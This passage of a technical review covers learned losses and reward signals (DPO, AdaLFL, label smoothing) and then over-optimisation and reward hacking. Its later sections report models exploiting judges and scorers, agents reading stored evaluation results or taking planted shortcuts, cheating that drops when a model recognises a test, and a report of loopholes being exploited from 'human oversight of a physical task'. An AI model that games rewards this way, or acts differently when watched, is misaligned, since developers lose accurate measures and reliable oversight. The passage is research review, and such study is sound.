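In the example, the first term is 0.59 for the better response and −0.41 for the other. The gap is 1, as it was between the original scores. Calculating Z for a real language model takes a great deal of compute, because Z is a sum over every possible response. But Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between their scores, so Z cancels.

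Substituting these expressions for the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula gives the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, ln(1 + e⁻ˣ), which was the baseline for DiscoPOP. As before, x is β times the difference between the better response's rise in log-probability since the start of training and the worse one's.

The language model trains on this loss directly, without a separate reward model and without generating responses during training. Each pair's gradient has a weight of 1/(1 + eˣ). This weight is 0.5 at the start, about 0.05 when x is 3, and about 0.95 when x is −3, so the pairs the model orders wrongly count most. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

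*Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (2023) tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that it did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training. But for a given pair of responses, the loss depends only on how likely the model makes the better one relative to the worse one. It can therefore fall even when both become less likely, provided that the worse one's probability falls by a larger proportion.

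Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes it hard to distinguish learned losses from fixed ones. Its formula never changes, and the human judgements enter as training examples, as labels do with cross-entropy. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same judgements first train a reward model, which then supplies the training signal. Both methods have the same optimal policy under the Bradley–Terry model, so whether we call the loss learned depends on where the data enter.

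A separate reward model still has two practical advantages over DPO. It can score new responses as the policy writes them, while DPO in its basic form learns only from pairs already collected. Other people can also test or reuse the reward model. DPO's equivalent is the difference in log-probability between two language models, so using it as a score requires both.

### Adding rewards that a program can check

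A program can mark some answers without human judgement, for example by comparing a number with an answer key or running tests on code. *K2-Think* (2025) trained a reasoning model with rewards from such checks on nearly 92,000 prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, and describes this as simpler and cheaper than training on preferences. The program still needs a known answer or a set of tests, and *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that open-ended tasks usually lack these.

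Recent work therefore often matches the reward to the task. *DCRL* (2026) divides current methods into rule-based rewards, such as code tests, and learned reward models, including DeepSeek-GRM, which is meant to score many kinds of task. The rubric-based judges described earlier also cover tasks without an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that one system did better with a mixture of checkable rewards for closed problems and rubric rewards for open questions than with either alone. These papers don't establish how the largest laboratories balance the two kinds of reward.

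Developers can also combine both types of reward on the same answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that being able to check an answer doesn't settle what to reward or by how much. It mentions style, consistency and length as further things to reward, citing 2026 reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi. For example, a developer might give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then add a learned style score between 0 and 1 multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 0.2, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one, but with a weight of 1.5, a polished wrong answer can earn 1.5 while a clumsy correct one earns only 1.

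Even a small weight on the style score can matter more as training goes on. Once the learner solves a problem every time, the program gives all its responses the same mark, so under GRPO the style score alone determines which responses become more likely. A developer could avoid this by dropping such problems from training, or keep them if they consider this the right time to work on style.

### Human data in place of a task loss

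While the outer loop in ML3 could compute the task loss exactly, as often as computing resources allowed, human judgements are noisy and limited in number. Even if people behaved exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they would choose the worse response 27% of the time in the example above. After 100 comparisons of that pair, the estimated gap could easily be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. Most pairs get far fewer comparisons, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs.

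More data would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't correct errors that people share. If most people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward false confidence. A task loss based on the right answers would penalise it. New comparisons from the same people can't reveal the problem, because they would contain the same error.

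The three kinds of data also leave different gaps. A discriminator rewards what is typical of its examples, so a generator trained on badly lit photographs learns to produce badly lit photographs. Demonstrations don't show what to do in situations the expert never faced, such as the locked study, and comparisons cover only the responses that people saw.

People who write a task loss by hand at least know what they asked for. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) tried to recover that knowledge for learned rewards. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses a second language model to describe how a model's responses changed between versions saved during training. It then selects descriptions one at a time, choosing those that best account for the reward, to produce a short weighted list of objectives in plain words.

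On popular open-source reward models, such lists of aims captured more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. They included expected aims, such as concise summaries and logical code. But in a case study of safety training, Chen and colleagues also found that the reward had made the model more willing to discuss illegal acts, which other methods rarely detected. Nobody had written that objective down, and it was found only after the model had trained on it.

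## Whether learned losses gain anything that simpler tuning would not

Papers on learned losses usually report faster training, lower error or both. Sceptics mostly accept these results but suspect that the learned loss may have the same effect as a better step size or a known way to prevent overfitting. A few more tuning runs with cross-entropy might then have brought the same gain.

### Loss scale and step size

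For any positive constant c,

θ − α∇(cL) = θ − (cα)∇L

Under plain gradient descent, multiplying a loss by c has the same effect as multiplying the step size by c. The outer loop can easily rescale a loss network's output, and doing so improves the outer objective whenever the engineer has picked a poor step size.

Changing the step size alone can change a result substantially. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports the cross-entropy of a language model with 85 million parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) at five step sizes. With a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens, the loss ranged from 3.14 to 3.78, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 4.3% and 2.3% for the right token. Doubling the default step size, which matched GPT-3's for a model of that size, lowered the loss from 3.18 to 3.14.

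The equivalence is exact only for plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each slope by a running average of its recent size, so a constant multiplier has almost no effect. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, complicates matters in another way. If λ is its strength, the update becomes

θ − α(c∇L + λθ) = θ − cα(∇L + (λ/c)θ)

Tripling the loss has the same effect as tripling the step size and dividing λ by three, so a learned loss can change both settings without changing its shape.

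Raymond and colleagues trained AllCNN-C at a range of step sizes to check whether EvoMAL's gains came from hidden tuning. When the step size was too small, EvoMAL had an artificially large lead over cross-entropy because the search had compensated for the bad setting. Near the best step size, EvoMAL still did better. This suggests that the scale of the learned loss explains some of the reported gains but not all of them, though the check covered only one network.

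### A loss that changes at every step

AdaLFL (adaptive loss function learning) provides a broader test. It begins like ML3, with 2,500 outer steps that each use a new learner and a single inner step. ML3 would then freeze the loss. AdaLFL instead starts the real training run and keeps updating the loss throughout:

1. The learner takes a gradient step on the current learned loss, using a batch of training data.
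2. The updated learner makes predictions for another batch, normally from the 10% of the data held back for validation.
3. The task loss (cross-entropy or mean squared error) scores those predictions, and the chain rule gives its slope with respect to the parameters of the loss network.
4. The loss network takes a very small step against that slope, and the learner continues from where it is.

The outer step size is 0.00001 during this run, a hundredth of its value in the first phase. Larger values can make the loss change so abruptly that training becomes unstable.

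AdaLFL's loss network is about as large as ML3's but has different activation functions. ML3's output layer turned all negative values into values close to zero, which left flat regions where small and large errors got the same loss. AdaLFL's network doesn't flatten negative values this way. This change alone improved ML3 on most tasks, but by less than the continual updates did.

AdaLFL's outer loop still optimizes only one step ahead, although it now does so throughout training. In the noisy problem that Wu and colleagues analysed, choosing the best settings for each next step did worse than one fixed setting, so AdaLFL may still suffer from short-horizon bias. The loss it learns also can't be reused in other training runs, so any gain has to justify the extra computation within a single run.

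### AdaLFL against a learned step size

*Online Loss Function Learning* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early account of the method, compared it with cross-entropy and ML3. The October 2025 version, *Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions*, adds a control called MetaLR, which learns a single number, the step size, while the learner trains on an ordinary loss. MetaLR uses the same two phases and update schedule as AdaLFL. The table gives error rates on new images, averaged over ten runs. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

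| Task and network | Cross-entropy | ML3 | Learned step size | AdaLFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 7.66% | 7.10% | 7.56% | 6.97% |
| MNIST, two-layer network | 2.03% | 1.85% | 1.92% | 1.84% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1.25% | 0.94% | 0.97% | 0.91% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 10.36% | 10.24% | 9.66% | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C | 10.30% | 10.15% | 6.72% | 8.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.71% | 8.83% | 8.66% | 7.88% |
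| CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet | 12.26% | 11.62% | 11.73% | 10.83% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 30.46% | 31.08% | 22.88% | 26.68% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 5.12% | 5.00% | 3.67% | 4.41% |

The tests also included three regression tasks, about crime rates, diabetes and Californian house prices. AdaLFL had a lower error than the standard loss and ML3 on all twelve tasks, and beat the learned step size on nine. However, on three of those nine (LeNet-5, crime and house prices), results varied enough between runs that the lead could be due to chance. AdaLFL's defeats were also larger than its wins. It lost by 3.8 points on CIFAR-100, while its biggest win on a classification task was 0.9 points, with SqueezeNet.

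Logistic regression on MNIST gives the best evidence that the shape of a loss matters. Cross-entropy has no inferior local minima with this learner, so a better step size mainly helps it reach the same solution sooner. Learning the step size lowered the error by only 0.1 points. AdaLFL lowered it by 0.7 points and ML3's frozen loss by almost 0.6, presumably because a loss with a different shape leads to a different solution.

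On CIFAR-100, by contrast, most of the available improvement came from the step size. The team suggests that learning the step size directly was more effective because the fixed step size, taken from earlier papers, suited the three tasks that AdaLFL lost badly. That is plausible, although according to the appendix the same settings performed best on validation data. It also doesn't explain why AdaLFL failed to make nearly the same correction as the control, which should have been possible in principle because a loss network should be able to imitate cross-entropy multiplied by a constant. Perhaps one number is easier to learn during a single run than the roughly 1,800 parameters of a loss network.

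A more serious problem is that no method in the table had a step-size schedule. Cross-entropy with a fixed step size does not benefit from smaller steps near the end of training, while both adaptive methods can learn to provide that benefit. In the EvoMAL experiments, where the same researchers had tuned cross-entropy more carefully, cross-entropy had lower error on CIFAR-10 than AdaLFL has in the table with all four networks. On CIFAR-100, with a WideResNet of the same size, it matched the table's result for the learned step size. This makes AdaLFL's lead over cross-entropy much less impressive, although the comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments may differ in other ways.

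AdaLFL also gets gradients from the validation data, which the ordinary runs use only for choosing settings. On the diabetes task, AdaLFL had a squared error of 0.0420, compared with 0.0432 for the standard loss. When its outer loop used training data instead, the error rose to 0.0468, so the gain on that task depended on the validation data. On the crime task, switching to training data made almost no difference.

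The learned losses show signs of familiar tuning. Some penalized severe mistakes heavily at first and more mildly later. Their overall scale also changed during training, which amounts to a step-size schedule. Others became nearly flat once the learner had converged, leaving almost no gradient, so training effectively stopped, as it does when an engineer ends a run early to prevent overfitting.

### Longer horizons and running time

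If short-horizon bias is what holds ML3 back, training it with more inner steps should help. The AdaLFL paper tested this with AllCNN-C on CIFAR-10. ML3's error was 10.15% with one inner step, 9.78% with five, 9.85% with ten, 9.89% with fifteen and 9.74% with twenty, the most that fitted in the memory of a consumer graphics card. AdaLFL's error was well below all of these, at 8.35%. But the full run took 100,000 steps, so even the longest horizon covered only 0.02% of it. The test shows that slightly longer horizons are not enough, but it does not show whether a much longer one would be.

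Updating the loss at every step is expensive. The times below cover the whole process on one graphics processor, including the first phase.

| Task and network | Cross-entropy | ML3 | Learned step size | AdaLFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.10 hours | 0.38 hours | 0.64 hours | 0.67 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.81 hours | 2.18 hours | 8.21 hours | 8.38 hours |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 7.32 hours | 7.61 hours | 23.33 hours | 24.75 hours |
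| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 8.81 hours | 10.3 hours | 48.71 hours | 50.49 hours |

*Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* points out that the figures for cross-entropy leave out the time people spend tuning it, but 50 hours on CIFAR-100 is enough for five complete runs with cross-entropy, which could test several step sizes or schedules. Learning the step size the way AdaLFL learns the loss takes almost as long, so the faster alternative is to tune by hand. The paper also suggests updating the loss only once every 100 or 1,000 steps. This might remove most of the extra time, since the learned losses changed smoothly and often settled long before the end of training.

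AdaLFL also has settings of its own. With LeNet-5 on MNIST, an outer step size of 0.01 gave an error of 1.59%, worse than the 1.25% for cross-entropy. The smallest step size tried, 0.000001, gave the lowest error, 0.88%. The loss hardly changes during training at that step size, so most of the benefit on MNIST probably came from the first phase.

### Label smoothing in discovered losses

The other suspicion is that learned losses reproduce a known regulariser, meaning a technique that discourages a learner from fitting its training data too closely. The main candidate is label smoothing. With n categories and a smoothing of α (here not the step size), it changes the target for the right category from 1 to 1 − α + α/n, and for each of the others from 0 to α/n. With ten categories and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The learner then trains on cross-entropy against these targets:

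−Σ tᵢ ln pᵢ

Without smoothing, the loss on a correctly classified example keeps falling as the learner assigns more probability to the right category, so training keeps widening the gap between that category's raw score and each of the others. With smoothing, training stops widening the gap at ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, because a larger gap would raise the loss.

This limit has a price. Cross-entropy is lowest when the report equals the average target. For a yes-or-no question with a true probability of q, that average is

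(1 − α)q + α/2

With α = 0.1, the best report is 0.68 when q = 0.7 and 0.95 when the answer is always yes. All reports move towards one half, but they keep their order and stay on the same side of it, so the best choice of category does not change. Accuracy on new data may still rise because the learner overfits less, even though its probabilities are now slightly wrong. If a learner reached the best report exactly, subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.9 would undo the shift.

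It is unsurprising that searches keep finding losses that limit confidence. Searches score a loss by how well models trained with it perform, often on held-out data, where overconfidence hurts performance. If a search can produce a loss that limits confidence, that loss will often score better.

Gonzalez, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Effective Regularization Through Evolutionary Loss-Function Metalearning*, analysed how the losses from GLO and TaylorGLO regularize training. They wrote each gradient step as a sum over categories, with a coefficient for how strongly the loss pushes each category's probability up or down. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the effect depends on the difference between the coefficients. Cross-entropy always pushes the correct category's probability up, whereas Baikal and the TaylorGLO loss push it up while it is low and down once it is high. Applying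 the analysis to a real training run of AllCNN-C, they found that the TaylorGLO loss at first pulled the examples strongly towards their correct labels and later pushed most of them away.

With the published coefficients for that loss, and with equal probabilities for the nine wrong categories, training starts to lower the right category's probability once it passes about 0.11, barely above the 0.10 of a blind guess. Ordinary label smoothing would need an α of 0.99 for its loss to be lowest at the same probability. Yet TaylorGLO had raised this network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by three percentage points. A network trained this way can still rank the right category first, but its outputs should not be read as probabilities.

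Gonzalez and colleagues also proved that for every TaylorGLO loss with label smoothing there is another TaylorGLO loss that behaves identically without it. This is because smoothing replaces the label y with (1 − α)y + α/n, and substituting that into a third-order polynomial gives another third-order polynomial. So the search space already contained every degree of smoothing. But they did not set out to compare regularisers, and their analysis can't show whether an evolved loss beats cross-entropy with a well-chosen α.

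Raymond's analyses reach a similar conclusion by other routes. Many of AdaLFL's loss networks, like EvoMAL's best-studied formula, produce a loss that begins to rise as the probability of the right category approaches 1. AdaLFL can vary the amount of smoothing during a run, which a fixed α cannot do, although an engineer could also change α on a schedule. Raymond later turned the pattern into a hand-written method, sparse label smoothing. The search was useful as a source of ideas, and using the resulting method doesn't require an outer loop.

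There is some evidence of gains beyond smoothing. In the DomainBed tests by Gao and colleagues, the learned loss did better than label smoothing on PACS. Gonzalez and colleagues attacked trained networks by shifting every value in an image slightly in the direction that most increased the error. Networks trained on TaylorGLO losses withstood this better than those trained on cross-entropy, and losses evolved specifically to resist the attack did better still. The second result suggests a use for learned losses, because the search could aim directly at accuracy under attack, which is awkward to write as a smooth formula. But the attack comparisons did not include cross-entropy with label smoothing.

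### Small images and large models

Most tests of learned losses for classification use small image sets. The images in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN are 32 pixels wide. The largest network in the AdaLFL experiments has about 36 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have.

Researchers know far more about how cross-entropy behaves as models grow than about how learned losses do. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) studies 32 language models spanning five orders of magnitude in size. It splits cross-entropy into three parts and finds that only one, which it calls error-entropy, falls predictably as models grow. Error-entropy makes up most of the loss in small models but a smaller share in large ones. A new loss that helps a small model mainly by reducing error-entropy could therefore help a large one less, which an experiment at a single size can't reveal.

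The evidence from larger models is weaker. DiscoPOP's small lead with a 7-billion-parameter model could be due to chance. DiscoRL is the strongest large-scale result, but it learns a whole update rule for reinforcement learning, where the hand-written alternatives are much weaker than the standard losses for labelled data.

The gains have tended to be smaller when other researchers reran the methods. TaylorGLO's improvement on AllCNN-C, for example, was about a tenth as large in Raymond and colleagues' tests. In the AdaLFL experiments, ML3 did slightly worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 and had a much larger error than the standard loss on house prices (0.0276 against 0.0157). The group behind both reruns has competing methods, so it is not neutral, but its own baselines also reduced EvoMAL's lead. The gains shrink further when learned losses are reused on new tasks, as in the transfer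 results for EvoMAL and DiscoGen.

For a large language model, the extra computation could rule out AdaLFL in its present form. If pretraining took nearly six times as long, the benefit would have to be compared with that of spending the same money on more data or a larger model, either of which would probably help.

### A fair test

A fair test would give each loss its own search for the best step size, schedule and weight decay, with the same number of trials. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* meets part of this standard. It tried a range of step sizes at each of three model sizes and used the best one for all runs at that size (0.002 for two of the sizes and 0.001 for the third). Sharing one step size between losses works if they produce gradients of similar size, which learned losses often don't.

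The baseline should also include label smoothing with a tuned α and get the same data as the learned loss. If an outer loop takes gradients from validation examples, the baseline should be able to train on them too. Total computation should match, counting the search for the loss and any failed attempts. On CIFAR-100, this would mean comparing one AdaLFL run with the best of five cross-entropy runs, chosen on validation data before anyone looks at the test results.

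Training losses cannot be compared between learners trained with different loss functions. With ten categories and a smoothing of 0.1, a learner that matches its targets perfectly still has a loss of 0.50, while the same learner under plain cross-entropy could approach zero. Accuracy and ordinary cross-entropy on new data would give all the learners a common scale, and cross-entropy would also show whether a gain in accuracy had come with worse predicted probabilities.

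To separate the effect of a loss's shape from that of its scale, researchers could rescale every gradient to the same length before each step, under both losses. For a yes-or-no question with a single raw score, any sensible loss pushes the score up when the answer is yes and down when it is no, until the learner becomes overconfident. Any advantage that remained after rescaling would therefore have to come from how the loss weights the examples or from the point at which it stops rewarding confidence.

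## Whether a learned signal survives being optimised against

A critic can be accurate on ordinary outputs and still be a poor target for training. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether they score well because they are good or because the critic overrates them. Over-optimisation begins when raising the score no longer improves the outputs.

### Picking the best of 100

The simplest way to optimise against a critic is best-of-n sampling, in which the learner produces n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the critic's score is this quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

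If a critic scores 100 outputs, each score can be modelled as the output's true quality plus an independent error, both drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.4. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of a high score, and the top-scoring output has a true quality of only about 1.8. The critic is unbiased, since its errors average zero over all outputs, but choosing the top score favours outputs with positive errors.

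If the error has a standard deviation of s, quality makes up 1/(1 + s²) of the winner's score on average.

| Standard deviation of the critic's error | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The worst critic gives the highest winning score, so a high score is weak evidence of a good output. With 10,000 candidates and s = 1, the winner has a score of 5.4 but a quality of 2.7. In this simple model, further optimisation widens the gap between score and quality because it raises quality by less than it raises the score, but it never lowers quality.

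### When large errors are common

That conclusion depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/(2x²) for every x above 1, and negative errors are equally common. One output in 200 has an error above 10. Errors that large would practically never happen with a bell curve.

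With heavy-tailed errors, the largest error among 100 candidates is typically about 7, and among 10,000 it is about 70, while true quality rarely exceeds 4. A candidate that scores 7 then has an average true quality of about 0.5, compared with 3.5 if the errors followed a bell curve. For a candidate that scores 70, the average is about 0.04. Searching through more candidates makes the choice worse, until it is hardly better than picking at random.

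Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model may not prevent this. In the example, an error above 1,000 occurs once in two million outputs. A policy that produced such outputs once in a thousand times and otherwise stayed the same would raise its average score by at least 1 and barely change true quality, with a KL divergence of only 0.007 from the starting model. If the errors are rarer and larger, the divergence can be as small as one likes. But if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens, provided quality has no upper limit.

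Best-of-n sampling is less exposed to this failure because it can make an output at most n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that it avoids the severe form of the failure for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as the one in the example.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open-source reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. They searched for strings with unusually high scores, but using the best one in 1% of responses would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but the proof for light tails requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't.

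### The 2022 scaling study

Measuring over-optimisation means judging the true quality of many outputs at many stages of training, which would require a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and evaluated the results with the gold model.

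The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so 100 candidates give a divergence of 3.6 and a d of 1.9. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it disappears. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

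Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

True quality can't fall in the 100-candidate example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to outputs that differ from the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy could keep rewarding length after extra length had stopped helping. They also note that the gold model can't reveal mistakes in people's judgements, and that their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy strategically.

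Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality using GPT-4's comparisons and found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline in quality.

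### Experiments with newer reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K allow a true gain of no more than

σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

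where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise this limit, and it does so slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by 38%.

The experiments varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score for each proxy. These peaks closely followed the square root of ln M. A curve in ln M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns from increasing M. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model, so they don't show whether the same relationship holds when reinforcement learning changes the model.

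### Experiments with language-model judges

A model can also over-optimise against a rubric judge, which marks responses against written criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a panel of three frontier models from different developers. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

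| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| New credits rejected by the panel, medical questions | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits rejected by the panel, science questions | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score after medical training | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | 0.316 at the end, still rising |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the other judge. Both made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions: they credited answers that met only part of a criterion, claims that the answer merely implied, and content that was only loosely related.

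Even the strong judge didn't ensure better answers overall. Judges with the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the original model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics rewarded answers for including particular content and gave too little weight to these other qualities, so a judge that applied them perfectly would have had the same problem.

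Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of a judge's errors a learner exploits first. They studied 14 kinds of empty or formulaic answer that judges sometimes mark as correct. They defined the exposure of each as the share of the learner's responses that contained it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. With their 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step.

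The learner exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. On hard prompts, the learner exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model that judge was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one of three.

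Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts. The version of GRPO in these experiments divides the difference between each reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, a single rewarded response gets an advantage of about 2.5, but if six responses earn the reward, each gets only about 0.5. An exploit therefore has more influence on training when the learner rarely finds a correct answer.

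These results don't mean that every flaw in a judge will ruin training. The original learner almost never produced the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data. They saw no exploitation within 300 steps in control runs without the added patterns.

### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

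J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, a change of policy can improve one return while making the other worse.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, while the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, the proxy is unhackable. Raising the proxy reward requires cleaning at least one more of the two counted rooms, and the robot can lose at most the kitchen, so the true reward cannot fall. But a proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

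The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can randomise its choices. Cleaning only the attic with probability 0.1 gives a return of 0.1 under both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen gives 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

The main theorem generalises this. If the set includes all random policies, two rewards can be unhackable only when they rank every policy the same way or when one of them values all policies equally. This is because expected return is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Unless the two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if the set includes only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, because small changes in every direction are still available.

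A second theorem states that useful unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions, adding that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

The definition counts even a tiny disagreement over two policies as hackability, including policies that training might never reach. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking, but they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and recommend validating a trained policy before deployment. The theorem also applies to hand-written proxies, so it gives no reason to prefer them.

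### Fixed checkers can be gamed too

Supporters of learned signals can point to many failures of fixed ones. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) used language models to write and improve programs for five tasks, each with a fixed scorer. In one task, which was to schedule 300 transactions, the best-scoring program got five times the baseline's score by scheduling only three.

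Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. When Oved and colleagues reran the scheduling programs and required every transaction to be present, the apparent advantage over independent sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. Evolutionary search makes such faults worse because it copies the highest-scoring programs. In one run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit.

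An agent may also get access to the scoring process itself, and even a perfectly accurate answer key is of little use if the agent can read it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early tests in which agents could read stored results from previous evaluations. Across six sets of tests, every run that exploited this had a reported score of 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

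*BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often agents took optional shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. Seven agents took them in 57.1% of runs overall, with individual rates from 20.8% to 76.1%. Adding a rule to the prompt lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Language models classified the runs, so the exact figures depend on their judgments.

Newer models seem to cheat less, but a low rate in a recognisable test may understate how often a model cheats elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported preliminary cheating rates of about 10% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5 on another set of tests. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But in one of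 peralice's test environments, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of unexpected behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers, including 16 new first-hand accounts. In some, a system satisfied the literal reward without doing the intended task. In others, it got around limits that its developers thought were secure, including human oversight of a physical task. The collection also includes useful discoveries, such as unusual designs for quantum experiments. The failures vary widely, but a collection of surprising cases can't show how common such failures are.

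Learning to exploit a scorer can also affect behaviour on other tasks. Anthropic reported this in November 2025, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated it in an open-source training environment. Models that learned to exploit the reward did worse on separate tests for misaligned behaviour. Closing the loopholes reduced the effect, as did inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits the exploit so that using it no longer means disobeying instructions. Fine-tuning on invented documents to change what the model believed about exploitation didn't prevent the effect, even though the model appeared to have adopted the new belief.

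### How well the defences work

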